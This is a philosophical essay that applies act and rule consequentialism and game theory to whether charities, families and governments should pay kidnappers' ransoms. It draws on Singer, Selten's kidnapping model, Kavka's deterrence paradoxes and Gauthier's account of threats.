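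An act consequentialist must compare paying with every available option, not just refusing. If a rescue attempt carried the one-in-five risk of death seen in past raids on jihadists, the aid worker would be about as safe as with a ransom, and the group would get no money. This comparison makes rescue look better than it is, because governments presumably attempt the raids that look promising, and because a raid can also kill rescuers or fail to find anybody.

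The charity could also spend the money on something else. Even if the ransom caused no harm, it would save 0.56 of a life for $1 million, or one life for about $1.8 million. A vaccination programme that saved lives for less would do more good. This is uncomfortable, but it follows from counting everyone equally. The comparison applies only if the money would otherwise go to the programme, and donors who give specifically to bring the aid worker home might instead keep their money.

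### Two arguments against paying

In a 2014 essay published by the World Economic Forum, the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer argues against paying ransoms. He starts from the principle that we ought to use our resources to save the most lives. People who favour paying often ask us to imagine ourselves or our children as the captives. Singer replies that we fail to imagine ourselves as one of the larger number of people killed by Islamic State and other terrorist groups.

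According to Singer, ransoms gave such groups an estimated $125 million over six years, which let them arm more militants. Each ransom for a Westerner also gives militants a reason to seize another. Singer cites John Allen, the American general then coordinating the coalition against Islamic State, who argued that one should also count the Americans whom militants never seized because they knew they would get no ransom. Singer concludes that refusing to pay is the only ethical policy and that every government should adopt it.

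Singer doesn't estimate how many deaths the ransoms led to, but we can work out roughly how many there must have been for his argument to hold. With *r* at 0.5, refusing is better once $1 million leads to more than 0.185 deaths. If deaths rise in proportion to the money, that is about 23 deaths for $125 million. In *The Case for Paying Ransoms*, published in The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Simon Critchley writes that kidnapping may have supplied about half of the operating budget of al-Qaeda and its affiliates. It would be surprising if that much money had led to fewer than 23 deaths in six years.

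For larger ransoms, even fewer deaths per dollar would be enough for the harm to outweigh the benefit to the hostage. Singer reports that France paid $40 million for four citizens in 2013, or $10 million each. At that price, two or three deaths per $125 million would be enough. Bargaining the demand down therefore has some moral value, since it reduces the harm without reducing the benefit.

Singer's argument is stronger on what ransoms fund than on the kidnappings they encourage, because no one can count the Americans who, on Allen's account, were never kidnapped. In *Kidnapped*, Howard also ranks the objection about funding above the one about encouraging kidnapping, but does not base this on a count of deaths.

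Moen (2011), writing about the Johansens, a Danish family held by Somali pirates, puts more weight on how paying ransoms encourages further hostage-taking. The pirates collected $58 million in ransoms in 2009 and $238 million in 2010. Moen compares this increase to the rise in tribute paid to Viking raiders, from 11,500 ounces of silver in 990 to 650,000 in 1012. He adds that pirates left Russian and Iranian ships alone after both countries had refused to negotiate and attacked the hijackers.

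A fourfold rise in a year might mean that *r* was above 1. Each ransom would then lead to more than one new kidnapping, and the business would keep growing until it ran short of ships or recruits. But income from ransoms can also grow because pirates demand more for each ship. A reader commenting on Moen's essay pointed out that Russian and Chinese companies used armed guards and sailed in convoys. That could explain why pirates avoided their ships, whatever their governments thought about ransoms.

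Moen wants states to attack the pirates with overwhelming force, not simply refuse to pay, so his argument mainly compares paying with a military campaign. It doesn't show that refusing to pay without a campaign would have done more good than ransoming the Johansens. In reply to comments, Moen limited his proposal to states. He said that individuals and companies might have good reason to pay and that it would be harsh to condemn them.

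### The case for paying in secret

Critchley argues that the British and American governments should have paid Islamic State whatever was necessary and then denied it, as he believes France and Spain did. He thinks this would probably have saved Foley, Sotloff, Haines and Henning. It would have given Islamic State more money, but the group already had considerable resources. Critchley agrees that announcing a policy of paying would invite future kidnappings, so he wants governments to keep condemning ransoms in public, and he readily admits that this is hypocrisy.

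Critchley also argues that the beheading videos helped bring about the American air strikes in Syria, which he considers very expensive and probably ineffective. The sum for the aid worker leaves this effect out. If refusing ransoms contributed to a war, the consequences for hostages could be a small part of the total. The causal claim is doubtful, though, because Foley's killers cited American bombing that had already begun.

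The journalist Graeme Wood replied in The New York Review of Books' *Ransoms* that prices don't stay secret. After Foley's death, the head of the news organisation he had worked for said private backers had been ready to pay about $5 million, and Arabic-language media led their reports with that figure. Wood also notes that the price of a French hostage rose from a few hundred thousand dollars to millions within ten years. The official denials evidently didn't stop kidnappers from learning what they could charge. This is a serious problem for Critchley, because a government can hide a ransom from voters much more easily than from the people who receive it.

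Wood also thinks Critchley underestimates what ransoms did for Islamic State. By most estimates the group earned $1 million to $2 million a day from oil. The tens of millions it received for European hostages therefore equalled about a month's oil revenue, and it reportedly wanted $132 million for Foley alone. A ransom of $1 million, however, would have equalled a day of oil sales at most. Critchley's point about resources is therefore persuasive for a payment of that size, but only when the captors are that rich.

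Neither *r* nor *f* includes the harm done when organisations withdraw from dangerous areas. Wood describes Syria as having almost no reporters left, because news organisations would not risk a kidnapping. If aid agencies withdraw for the same reason, the people who depended on them suffer too, even if nobody else is ever seized.

### Whether one payment makes a difference

The charity might object that a group that has already collected ten ransoms will keep kidnapping whether or not it gets an eleventh. Every payer can say the same, yet the ransoms together may keep the group in business. If no single payment makes a difference, an act consequentialist seems to have no reason to condemn any of them.

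Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, answers this objection with the example of a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases have no effect on how many chickens farmers raise, but every twenty-fifth purchase triggers an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold has a 1/25 chance of triggering that order, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one more chicken raised. More generally, if *n* acts lead to a total harm *B* and each is equally likely to be the trigger, the expected harm of each is *B*/*n*.

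Suppose the aid worker's captors set up a new cell each time they collect another $5 million, and each cell kills one person. A ransom of $1 million has a one-in-five chance of bringing them to the next $5 million, so it causes 0.2 deaths on average. That is just above the limit of 0.185 when *r* is 0.5, so the charity should refuse, even though there is a four-in-five chance that its payment would not lead to a new cell.

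Kagan rejects dividing the total harm among everyone who contributed to it. If a hundred ransoms funded fifty deaths, the charity's share would be half a death, but we can't tell from that share what would have happened if the charity hadn't paid.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that an act's expected effect can be far smaller than the average effect. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 the next month only if he sold more than 18,000. Somebody who knows this can buy a shirt and be almost certain that it won't lead Richard to print more, because sales are so far below the threshold. The calculation with the crates works only if the customer has no idea how close the next order is.

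So the charity needs to know how close its payment would bring the group to doing something new. A group with a large oil income may, like Richard, have so much money in reserve that another $1 million changes nothing. A gang that spends each ransom on its next kidnapping has no such reserve. If the captors are short of money and already planning an attack, one payment could do much more harm than the average payment.

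Budolfson's objection seems weaker against the claim that ransoms encourage kidnapping. No farmer notices one purchase among the millions of chickens that shoppers buy. But kidnappers collect few ransoms and bargain over each one, and news of the amount paid spreads, so a single payment of $1 million could noticeably change how much they expect to get for the next hostage.

A different worry is that most of a payment's effects are impossible to foresee. The aid worker might have a grandchild who starts a war, or one who prevents it. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, argues that such possibilities add nothing to the expected difference in value between two acts, because we have no more reason to expect one grandchild than the other. *The Cluelessness Objection*, an essay on utilitarianism.net, similarly holds that saving a child's life has an expected value of one life saved, however little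 we know about the distant future.

Greaves is more troubled by cases where there are specific reasons to expect an act to have indirect effects, but the reasons conflict and nobody knows how to weigh them. Ransoms fit this description rather well. Paying may fund attacks, but negotiating may also yield information that leads to the kidnappers. Refusing may deprive a group of money, or it may lead the group to murder hostages on film and draw other countries into a war. These effects don't cancel out as the imaginary grandchildren do. The charity can try a range of values for *r* and *f*, and if the verdict changes within the plausible range, an act consequentialist has to admit not knowing which choice is right.

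### Special ties and the method of deciding

The mother of a kidnapped aid worker may find the calculation monstrous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the related case of a man who can save either his drowning wife or a drowning stranger. The philosopher Bernard Williams held that the man would have "one thought too many" if he worked out the consequences before acting.

Consequentialists usually reply by distinguishing what makes an act right from how a person should go about choosing. The classic utilitarians Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick all denied that people should consciously aim at the general good in every act. A mother who pays a ransom without calculating the consequences may therefore still do what is right. If she does wrong, a consequentialist can still decline to blame her, because parents' willingness to do anything for their children does more good than harm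 overall.

The distinction is useful to the charity too. Its director may have to decide while a kidnapper shouts threats down the phone and supplies much of the information, so the director could easily misjudge both *r* and *f*. The director may do more good by following instructions written in calmer times, or by handing the case to an experienced negotiator. But following instructions doesn't make an act right by the act consequentialist's standard. If the instructions require refusal and paying would have done more good, refusing was wrong, even if it was sensible to follow them.

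On this reply, the mother needn't calculate, but she still may not favour her daughter. If her payment funds two deaths and saves one life, it is still wrong. Some consequentialists therefore change the standard to let each person give extra weight to those close to them. If the mother may give her daughter's life five times the usual weight, the expected gain from paying rises from 0.56 to 2.8. With *r* at 0.5, she may pay unless each ransom funds more than about 1.3 deaths.

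The drawback of this change is that two people can evaluate the same payment differently without either being mistaken. If the payment leads to an attack that kills a boy, his father could correctly judge that it made things worse. Extra weight also wouldn't clearly help the charity justify paying, because the charity has ties to all its staff, including those kidnappers might seize next.

### When the taker sets the terms

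*Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019), a set of Pomona College course notes, summarises another of Williams's objections as the complaint that utilitarianism holds us responsible for too much, including what other people do. The captors seized the aid worker and would be the ones to kill her, yet they can change what the charity ought to do by changing their threat. If they held three hostages and wanted the same $1 million for all of them, the expected gain from paying would rise to 1.68 lives, which could turn a duty to refuse into a duty to pay.

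An act consequentialist can reply that this is true of every emergency that somebody causes on purpose. An arsonist's choices determine which building the firefighters should enter, but the arsonist is still to blame for the fire. In one of Williams's own examples, a captain will shoot twenty prisoners unless a visitor named Jim shoots one of them. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right about what Jim should do, but he objected to treating the captain's killings as simply an effect that Jim had on the world.

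One possible reply to the objection is to count only consequences that don't depend on another person's free choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who receives a set of steak knives from a friend and, in a sudden rage, stabs her husband to death with one. Most people would say that she caused his death and her friend did not. On this view, the charity could ignore whatever the kidnappers later do with its money. But the kidnappers also freely choose to murder the aid worker if the charity refuses, or to release her if it pays, so the charity would have to ignore those outcomes too and would have almost nothing left to weigh except the $1 million.

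The objection is harder to answer when the kidnappers know how the charity decides. If they expect it to pay whenever paying does slightly more good than harm, they can set their demand and threat to meet that test. Each ransom might then pass, and kidnappers would keep coming back because they could rely on being paid. An act consequentialist can include some of this in *r*, since a payment that marks the charity as a dependable payer should lead to more kidnappings. But the aid worker is already a captive when the demand arrives, so refusing then can protect only other people. To protect her, the charity would have had to convince the kidnappers, before they decided to seize her, that it would refuse to pay.

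## Committing in advance to refuse

A *commitment* is a step that a possible payer takes in advance, where takers can see it, to make a later refusal certain or more likely. Commitments are hard to make because the payer's interests change once someone is taken hostage. The charity does best beforehand if every armed group believes the charity will never pay, but once the aid worker is captive, paying may be its best option.

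### The taker's decision

The charity first announces that it won't pay ransoms. The group then decides whether to seize one of the charity's staff. If it does, the charity decides whether to pay, and its announcement doesn't force it to refuse.

Before acting, the group compares what it expects to gain with what it expects to lose. Let *p* be the chance of payment as the group sees it, *R* the ransom, *b* any benefit apart from money, such as publicity, and *c* the cost of the operation, including the risk of arrest or death. With everything expressed in dollars, seizing a hostage is worthwhile for the group when

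*pR* + *b* > *c*

Suppose a kidnapping costs $100,000 to carry out and the group wants only money. If the ransom is $1 million, kidnapping is profitable when the probability of payment, *p*, is above 10%. This threshold changes a good deal with the cost and the size of the ransom.

| Ransom (*R*) | Other benefit (*b*) | Cost (*c*) | Kidnapping stops when the chance of payment falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
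| $1 million | 0 | $100,000 | 10% |
| $1 million | $50,000 | $100,000 | 5% |
| $1 million | $150,000 | $100,000 | It never stops |
| $200,000 | 0 | $100,000 | 50% |
| $1 million | 0 | $300,000 | 30% |
| $200,000 | 0 | $300,000 | It stops even if everybody pays |

A group that spends $100,000 on a kidnapping and values the publicity at $150,000 will go ahead even if it knows nobody will pay, so a commitment to refuse ransom cannot deter it. Kidnapping can also be unprofitable even when every family pays, if ransoms are low and the risk of arrest is high. This may be roughly the situation in the United States.

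*p* depends on what takers believe, and they may not know which agency a hostage works for. Suppose that ten aid agencies have equal numbers of foreign staff in a province and all ten pay. If one starts refusing and takers can't tell its staff from the others, *p* falls only from 100% to 90%. To bring it below 10%, all ten would have to refuse. If ransoms were $200,000, six refusals would be enough to deter takers. Takers who recognise the refusing agency's vehicles could avoid its staff, but they might then seize somebody else's.

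### Why takers doubt the announcement

The charity would most like there to be no kidnapping. If there is one, it would rather pay and get the aid worker back than refuse and probably lose her. By the time the demand arrives, it is too late to prevent the kidnapping, so the charity pays. The group can predict this beforehand and ignore the charity's announcement that it will refuse.

The charity would therefore be better off if it were unable to pay. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) credits the strategist Thomas Schelling and others with noticing that someone who wants to deter others may gain from having fewer options, knowing less or being irrational.

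Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*. A plan is time inconsistent if it is best when someone makes it but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. The inconsistency disappears if the payer still has enough to gain from refusing once the kidnapping has happened. That may be true of a government that expects to deal with kidnappers every year, but not of the aid worker's family, which hopes never to deal with one again.

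Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used a simple game to study when a government would want to commit in advance to not negotiating, which in their game means conceding nothing. As Sandler and Arce (2003) describe the game in *Terrorism & game theory*, the government first decides how much to spend on security, and higher spending makes an attempt to seize hostages more likely to fail. The terrorists then estimate their chances of taking hostages and of winning a concession, and they attack if they expect to gain overall. The game can end with no attack, a failed attack, or a successful attack with or without a concession.

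Security, like refusal to pay, makes kidnapping less profitable. If half of all attempts fail, a group that spends $100,000 on each attempt and demands $1 million needs a 20% chance of being paid for each captive to break even, compared with 10% if every attempt succeeded.

In Lapan and Sandler's game, the government doesn't know in advance how much it will lose by refusing to concede, because that depends on whom the terrorists capture. Suppose it puts the damage from breaking its pledge at 5 and the loss of an ordinary hostage at 3. It will refuse to concede for that hostage, but it will give in if terrorists seize a school class whose loss it puts at 20. Sandler and Arce mention Israel's readiness in May 1974 to trade prisoners for schoolchildren captured at Maalot, and the Reagan administration's arms sales to Iran. A hostage-taker who understands this will look for hostages valuable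 enough to make the government break its pledge.

Lapan and Sandler found that a pledge to refuse works fully only under four conditions. Terrorists must believe it, the government must know in advance what it stands to lose, terrorists must gain nothing except through concessions, and security must be good enough to keep terrorists from taking hostages. Sandler and Arce regard all four as doubtful in practice. A government with security that good would hardly need the pledge. A declared policy therefore needs a way to hold the government to it. Sandler and Arce suggest a constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty for breaking the pledge.

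### Why families believe the threat

Kidnappers have a credibility problem too. Killing the aid worker would earn the group nothing, so her family might doubt the threat. The game theorist Reinhard Selten built a model of this problem in 1976, and *Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) sets out his model in full.

A kidnapper decides whether to take a hostage and, if so, demands a sum *D*. The family offers *C*, which can be anything from nothing to the whole demand. A low offer may enrage the kidnapper so much that he kills the hostage against his own interest. Selten gave this the probability

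α = *a*(1 − *C*/*D*)

where *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how dangerous it is to offer too little. If the kidnapper keeps his temper, he chooses between releasing the hostage for *C* and killing her. The police then catch him with probability *q*. If they catch him after a release, the family recovers its money and he suffers a loss of *X*. His loss is at least as great if he has killed the hostage. The family's loss from her death is *W*, and both sides know all these values.

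Selten solved the game by working backwards from the end. A kidnapper who keeps his temper always releases the hostage, even for nothing, because killing her brings no money and may bring a heavier punishment. The family pays only because he might lose control. His best demand is the largest sum that the family will pay in full:

*D* = [*a*/(1 + *a*)] × [*W*/(1 − *q*)]

He takes a hostage only if *aW*/(1 + *a*) is greater than *qX*.

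Suppose that the aid worker's family would give up $2.7 million to prevent her death, that *a* is 0.5 and that the police catch one kidnapper in ten. The kidnapper's best demand is then $1 million. Paying it costs the family $900,000 on average, because it has a one-in-ten chance of getting the money back. Offering nothing carries a 50% risk of her death, an expected loss of $1.35 million, so the family pays. If the kidnapper had known that the family would offer nothing, he would have had no reason to seize her, and the family would have lost nothing.

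Asking for more money doesn't help the kidnapper in this model. If he asks for $2 million, the family offers $500,000 and the hostage has a 37.5% chance of dying. If he asks for $3 million or more, the family offers nothing.

Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright (2019), in *To pay or not*, adapt the model to ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until somebody pays. They point out that without the risk of irrational violence, the best demand would be zero. The criminal gains if he cannot accept a low offer, just as the family would gain if it could not make a high one. He also gains if he cannot cheat. If he would do better to keep the money and not return the files, victims would expect this and pay nothing, leaving him no reason to attack.

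Limiting what a family can pay also makes kidnapping less attractive. Cartwright and colleagues note that the kidnapper's best demand never exceeds what his victim can afford. If the aid worker's family can raise only $200,000 and the chance of arrest is 10%, he would keep $180,000 on average. He will stay at home if he would give up more than $1.8 million to avoid arrest. With a ransom of $1 million, that threshold is $9 million. Raising the chance of arrest to 50% would also lower the threshold from $9 million to $1.8 million. However, the best demand would rise to $1.8 million, because the family would be more likely to get its money back.

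Iqbal and colleagues changed the model so that the chance of arrest depends on whether the hostage survives. Releasing her remains the kidnapper's best choice if the police pursue killers harder, but killing her may become the better choice if a release makes his capture more likely. Paying the ransom and then hunting the kidnappers is therefore risky unless the police are at least as likely to catch a group that murders its hostage as one that releases her.

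The model leaves out much of the ransom problem. It has only one family and no later victims, so refusing has no benefit once the kidnapper has taken the hostage. Nobody can measure *a*, and real kidnappers often don't know what a family can pay. In a variation by Cartwright and colleagues, a criminal who can't tell richer victims from poorer ones may set a ransom that only the richer ones can afford, so the poorer ones offer nothing and lose their files. In a kidnapping, the equivalent would be a hostage dying even though the family was willing to pay all it could.

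### How to make a refusal believable

Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, lists three ways to make a commitment credible: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs and manipulating risk. A law against paying ransoms can do the first by blocking the money or the second by punishing the payer.

A punishment has to be heavy to stop a family from paying. In the example above, refusing costs the family $450,000 more than paying, so it will still pay if the expected penalty is smaller than that. If prosecutors bring charges in only one case in ten, the penalty would have to be equivalent to losing more than $4.5 million. Takers can work this out too, so a rarely enforced ban will hardly lower *p*. Freezing a family's accounts is more effective in principle, because it doesn't depend on deterring people who are already terrified for somebody else.

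The charity could also hand the decision to somebody who can't or won't pay. Its trustees might give an outside body sole control of emergency funds and forbid it to spend them on ransoms. Kavka describes a military version in which a defender gives control of a threatened punishment to a machine or to people known to be eager to inflict it. The charity's arrangement fails if the trustees can take back control in a crisis, or if donors and relatives can raise a ransom without them.

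Manipulating risk could mean making payment depend on several people. If a charity, its bank and a government official must all approve a ransom, and each independently has a 40% chance of agreeing, the chance of payment is 6.4%. A hostage-taker who needs at least a 10% chance of payment would be deterred, even though nobody has promised to refuse.

The remaining option, and the most painful, is to build a reputation for refusing. A potential payer who refuses when paying would be easier gives kidnappers evidence about what it will do next time, but a hostage may die each time it refuses. A charity that has one kidnapping in twenty years can't build much of a reputation this way, and kidnappers may never hear about what it did.

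Secret payments undermine all of these commitments because, as Wood replied to Critchley, word of the prices gets out. If a government publicly refuses every ransom but secretly pays two in ten, hostage-takers will put the chance of payment at 20%, twice what makes kidnapping worthwhile. The government's policy then does much of the harm of refusing every ransom without deterring anybody.

A commitment to refuse ransoms that deters only some hostage-takers leaves the hostages taken by the rest worse off. On the release rates used earlier for the aid worker, a hostage has a 0.19 chance of not going free if somebody pays and a 0.75 chance if nobody does. If only hostages count, a commitment must prevent about three-quarters of kidnappings before it saves lives. If each ransom also funds an average of 0.185 deaths elsewhere, preventing half is enough. Brandt and colleagues' highest estimate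 is that refusing spared Americans and Britons an 87% increase in kidnappings, which means it prevented about 47% of those that would otherwise have happened. That is below both thresholds, so the case for committing to refuse depends heavily on what ransoms pay for.

### Bargaining as a middle course

In much of the ransom trade, the victim's family or employer pays rather than refuses, but bargains the price down first. In *Kidnap* (2019), the economist Anja Shortland describes how a small group of insurers, centred on Lloyd's of London, keeps ransoms down. The insurers typically reimburse a ransom after the family or employer has raised it, so the negotiator doesn't have a large sum ready to hand over. Specialist consultants advise the family to start low and raise its offer in smaller and smaller steps, to convince the kidnappers that the money is running out and that waiting will gain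 them little.

Shortland explains this discipline by arguing that one generous ransom raises the price of every later hostage. An insurer with many clients has to pay those higher prices, whereas a family paying for one relative does not. Insurance therefore gives someone in the negotiation a reason to care about future victims, or at least insured ones. Governments that pay large sums to bring citizens home quickly have less reason for restraint, since their officials don't pay out of their own pockets.

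Bargaining the $1 million demand down to $200,000 would give the group less money and raise the chance of payment that kidnappers need to break even from 10% to 50%, which makes other people's refusals more effective. But kidnapping would still be profitable if everyone paid the lower price, because $200,000 is twice the cost of the operation. To make it unprofitable, the ransom would have to fall further or the risk of arrest would have to rise.

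The harm from this restraint falls on the aid worker. Bargaining can keep her captive for weeks or months longer, and a low offer might provoke violence. In Selten's model, answering a $1 million demand with $200,000 carries a 40% risk of death when *a* is 0.5. A good negotiator tries to make the low offer look like a sign of poverty rather than defiance, so that the kidnappers lower their demand.

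Insurance can work against that aim. If kidnappers know that the charity has a policy, they will treat the policy limit as the sum available. The model in *Kidnap Insurance and its Impact on Kidnapping Outcomes* suggests that a market for such cover can survive when the family and the kidnapper are both self-interested and fully informed. In practice, insurers try to keep kidnappers from learning about the cover, and policies commonly require clients to keep it secret. Hiding the ability to pay strengthens the payer's position, but if the payer has secretly paid ransoms before, that position weakens as soon as kidnappers find out.

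Bargaining is the most promising option for a payer who can't credibly commit to refusing. Kidnappers have more reason to believe a family that says it can't raise more than $200,000, which is often true, than one that says it will never pay, which almost no family would hold to.

### Carrying out a refusal that has failed to deter

Suppose the charity adopted a firm policy of refusing ransoms ten years ago, and hostage-takers left its staff alone because of it until a group that had never heard of the policy seized the aid worker. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the charity could pay without other hostage-takers finding out, and that the money would fund no further harm. The policy was right when the charity adopted it, but it isn't clear that refusing is still right in this case.

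Kavka raised this question about nuclear weapons. In his example, a nation can prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because its enemy would discover a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people without achieving enough to justify it. Kavka concluded that forming the intention can be right even though carrying it out would be wrong. People usually judge an intention by the act it leads to, but a deterrent intention has its own effects, and if it succeeds, the act never happens.

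Kavka assumes that one should do the most useful thing when a very great deal is at stake. One $1 million ransom hardly meets that condition, though a national policy affecting hundreds of possible hostages might come closer. He also admits that few real situations fit his description, because bluffing usually has a good chance of working. Bluffing about ransoms is less likely to work for a payer that hostage-takers deal with repeatedly, because they learn whether it actually pays.

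A good and rational director who believes that refusing would be wrong once the group holds the aid worker can't sincerely intend in advance to refuse. To form that intention, she would have to either treat the moral reasons against refusing as less than decisive, in which case she isn't fully good, or treat them as decisive but plan to ignore them, in which case she isn't rational. Kavka calls someone in her position a "captive in the prison of his own virtue". Her only way out may be to make herself morally worse, for instance by learning to care more about punishing wrongdoers than about saving innocent people. The charity's equivalent would be to appoint a director who cares more about the policy than about the staff.

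Derek Parfit defends a similar conclusion about rationality in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, taken from Schelling, an armed robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a short time, then tells the robber to kill his children because he loves them. Threats are now useless against him, and the robber's best course is to leave before the police arrive. Taking the drug was rational, but what the man does under its influence is irrational. On Parfit's view, it could have been rational for the charity to make itself ignore threats, even if its later refusal was not rational.

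David Gauthier argued against this separation between adopting a policy and acting on it. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) summarises Gauthier's early argument. If an agent does best by intending an act, the intention is rational, and a rational intention makes the act rational too, even if the act no longer serves the agent's ends. On this argument, the charity should refuse because it was right to adopt the policy.

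Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, replied that forming the intention and carrying it out are two acts at different times, and that each needs its own assessment. The first can be right and the second wrong without contradiction. Lewis also describes somebody prepared to carry out a terrible retaliation as a mixture of good and evil, and sees no need for a single verdict on their whole character. On this view, one could admire the charity's director for protecting the staff for ten years and still condemn her for letting one of them die to no purpose.

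Gauthier returned to the problem a decade later in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), which begins with two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. The farmer with the later crop will help with the early harvest only if he believes the other will help him in return. The other is about to sell his farm and move to Florida, so once his own crops are in, he has nothing to gain from helping. If at each point he does whatever is best for him from then on, his neighbour will foresee that he won't help, and both will harvest alone. Gauthier argues that he should keep to a plan if keeping to it leaves him better off than if he had never made it.

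Gauthier applies the same reasoning to a puzzle invented by Kavka. A rich scholar will pay you $1 million at midnight if he believes you intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day. By morning you either have the money or you don't, so drinking can't earn you anything. Kavka thinks drinking it couldn't be rational. Gauthier thinks it is, because someone willing to drink it gets $1 million for a day of illness and so ends up better off than someone who isn't willing.

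This argument doesn't extend to the charity's refusal, because Gauthier found that threats differ from assurances. Honouring an assurance can leave a person better off than making none, because the other side has already done its part. Carrying out a failed threat normally leaves a person worse off than never having made it, because it didn't prevent what it was meant to. In the example from Selten's model, refusing costs the family $1.35 million on average, while paying without having announced a policy would have cost it $900,000. By Gauthier's test, the family shouldn't carry out its refusal, and if it knows this in advance, it can't sincerely commit to refusing. Gauthier called the result "somewhat embarrassing" because he had previously defended deterrence.

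The comparison may give a different result for a policy that has already prevented other kidnappings. Gauthier introduces policies later in the essay as a more complex kind of intention. Suppose that without its policy the charity would have had five kidnappings in ten years and paid each time. At a 0.19 risk of death for each hostage, it would have expected 0.95 deaths. With the policy it has had one kidnapping, and refusing to pay carries a 0.75 risk of death. If the test applies to the policy as a whole, the charity is better off than if it had never adopted it, even after refusing. Its position then resembles the toxin puzzle, where the agent receives the million dollars before having to drink the toxin.

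Lewis's reply still seems stronger for an act consequentialist. The charity keeps the benefit of its ten safe years whether or not it pays now. Paying would cut the aid worker's risk of death from 0.75 to 0.19 and, on the assumptions of the case, harm nobody.

An agreement between charities fits Gauthier's argument better than a threat does. If ten agencies promise one another that none will pay, each gains protection from the others' refusals and owes them its own refusal. An agency that benefits for years and then pays when one of its own staff is kidnapped is like the farmer who accepts his neighbour's help with the harvest and then moves to Florida without helping in return. Whether that obligation can outweigh the aid worker's life is a separate question, and she may never have agreed to the bargain.

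The charity's case also depends heavily on the assumptions of perfect secrecy and harmless money. Lewis points out that the paradox doesn't arise if carrying out a threat still serves some purpose, such as protecting a reputation deliberately put at stake. Most ransoms leave traces, and the kidnappers always know, so refusing will usually still have some deterrent value. The charity can weigh that value against the aid worker's life, as it would for any single payment.

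The disagreement matters most when a charity is designing its policy. If Gauthier is right about policies, a sincere resolve to refuse could be enough to deter hostage-takers who know the charity well. If Lewis and Kavka are right, a charity that reasons well will want to pay once the reasons for refusing no longer apply, and hostage-takers will expect it to. The charity would then need an arrangement that its director can't reverse, and it would have to accept beforehand that the arrangement may one day prevent a payment it ought to make.

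## Choosing the rule with the best consequences

For Kavka and Lewis, refusing a ransom can be wrong even if adopting the policy of refusal was right. A rule consequentialist instead judges the refusal by the best general rule on ransoms. The charity is right to refuse if that rule forbids payment, and may pay if the rule allows it.

### What the theory requires

According to Hooker's *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* (2020), an act is wrong if, only if, and because the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one "whose widespread internalization would produce the greatest expected value". A director who had internalized a rule against ransoms wouldn't look for a way around it.

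The definition refers to widespread rather than universal acceptance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if everybody accepted the code and obeyed it, nobody would need rules about punishment. Every rule takes effort to teach, so the best code for such a society would leave those rules out. The encyclopedia therefore assumes acceptance by about 90% of each new generation, which it describes as an arbitrary figure. Rules about ransoms need the same assumption, because if everybody had internalized a rule against kidnapping, there would be no ransoms.

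Which code is best can depend on how hard each one is to teach. In the encyclopedia's example, a complicated, demanding code would do five units more good than a simple one once people had accepted it. But teaching the complicated code would take away seven units of good and teaching the simple code would take away one, so the simple code comes out one unit ahead.

The difficulty of teaching a rule counts both for and against a flat ban on paying ransoms. "Never pay" is easier to remember than a rule with eight conditions. But rules that go against people's natural inclinations are hard to internalize, and a flat ban would require parents to leave a child with people who threaten to kill her. Hooker thinks the best code would require parents to take special responsibility for their own children, because children need somebody to do so. Teaching parents never to pay would work against an attachment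 that the same code is supposed to strengthen.

The best code also contains a clause about preventing disasters, which overrides the other rules. Hooker's examples are a death or long-lasting misery that somebody could prevent by breaking a fairly minor promise. If one death always counted as a disaster, the clause would override any rule against paying ransoms, since nearly every refusal puts a life at risk. But the encyclopedia suggests that what counts as a disaster may depend on which rule stands in the way, and that the clause applies only when the difference in expected value is very large. A rule against paying ransoms is meant to save lives, so the danger to one hostage can't be enough to set it aside, though the danger to two hundred might be. Hostage-takers who understood this would have a reason to seize two hundred people, and a rule consequentialist has to account for that incentive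 when wording the clause.

Most act consequentialists recommend rules too, partly because people who calculated case by case would lose one another's trust. Act and rule consequentialists might therefore recommend the same ransom policy to the charity. They disagree when following the policy does more harm than good, because only rule consequentialists can say that the director was right to follow it.

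Hooker finds the act consequentialist's position especially hard to accept when it is applied to blame. Act consequentialists usually hold that people should blame somebody only when blaming does good. If publicly blaming the director would calm the charity's donors, the trustees should blame her, even though she decided exactly as the theory recommends. Hooker concedes that this isn't inconsistent but calls it extremely counterintuitive. An act consequentialist can reply that how to decide, what is right and whom to blame are different questions, so they can have different answers.

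When choosing a ransom policy for a charity, an act consequentialist looks for the one that would do the most good given what everyone else does, while a rule consequentialist looks for the one that would do the most good if nearly everyone adopted it. If every other agency pays ransoms, the two can easily choose opposite policies.

### From Mill to Harsanyi

George Berkeley wrote in 1712 that people should design moral rules to serve the public good, but that the rules themselves should govern their actions. Philosophers disagree about whether John Stuart Mill held a similar view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, points to passages in which Mill compares moral rules to landmarks and direction-posts. On this "summary" conception, a rule records how past cases turned out. Someone who had seen many ransoms lead to further kidnappings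 might adopt the rule "don't pay", but could ignore it whenever a new case looked different.

Rawls contrasts this with a "practice" conception, on which rules define an activity and participants have no general authority to weigh each case. A batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole hasn't understood baseball. Similarly, people can't justify breaking a promise merely by saying it was best on the whole, because the point of promising is to give up that option so that others can plan. The legislator uses utilitarian arguments to design a practice, and the judge only applies it. Rawls used this distinction to defend utilitarians against the charge that they would punish the innocent, but he expected them to let people depart from a practice when following it would have extremely severe consequences.

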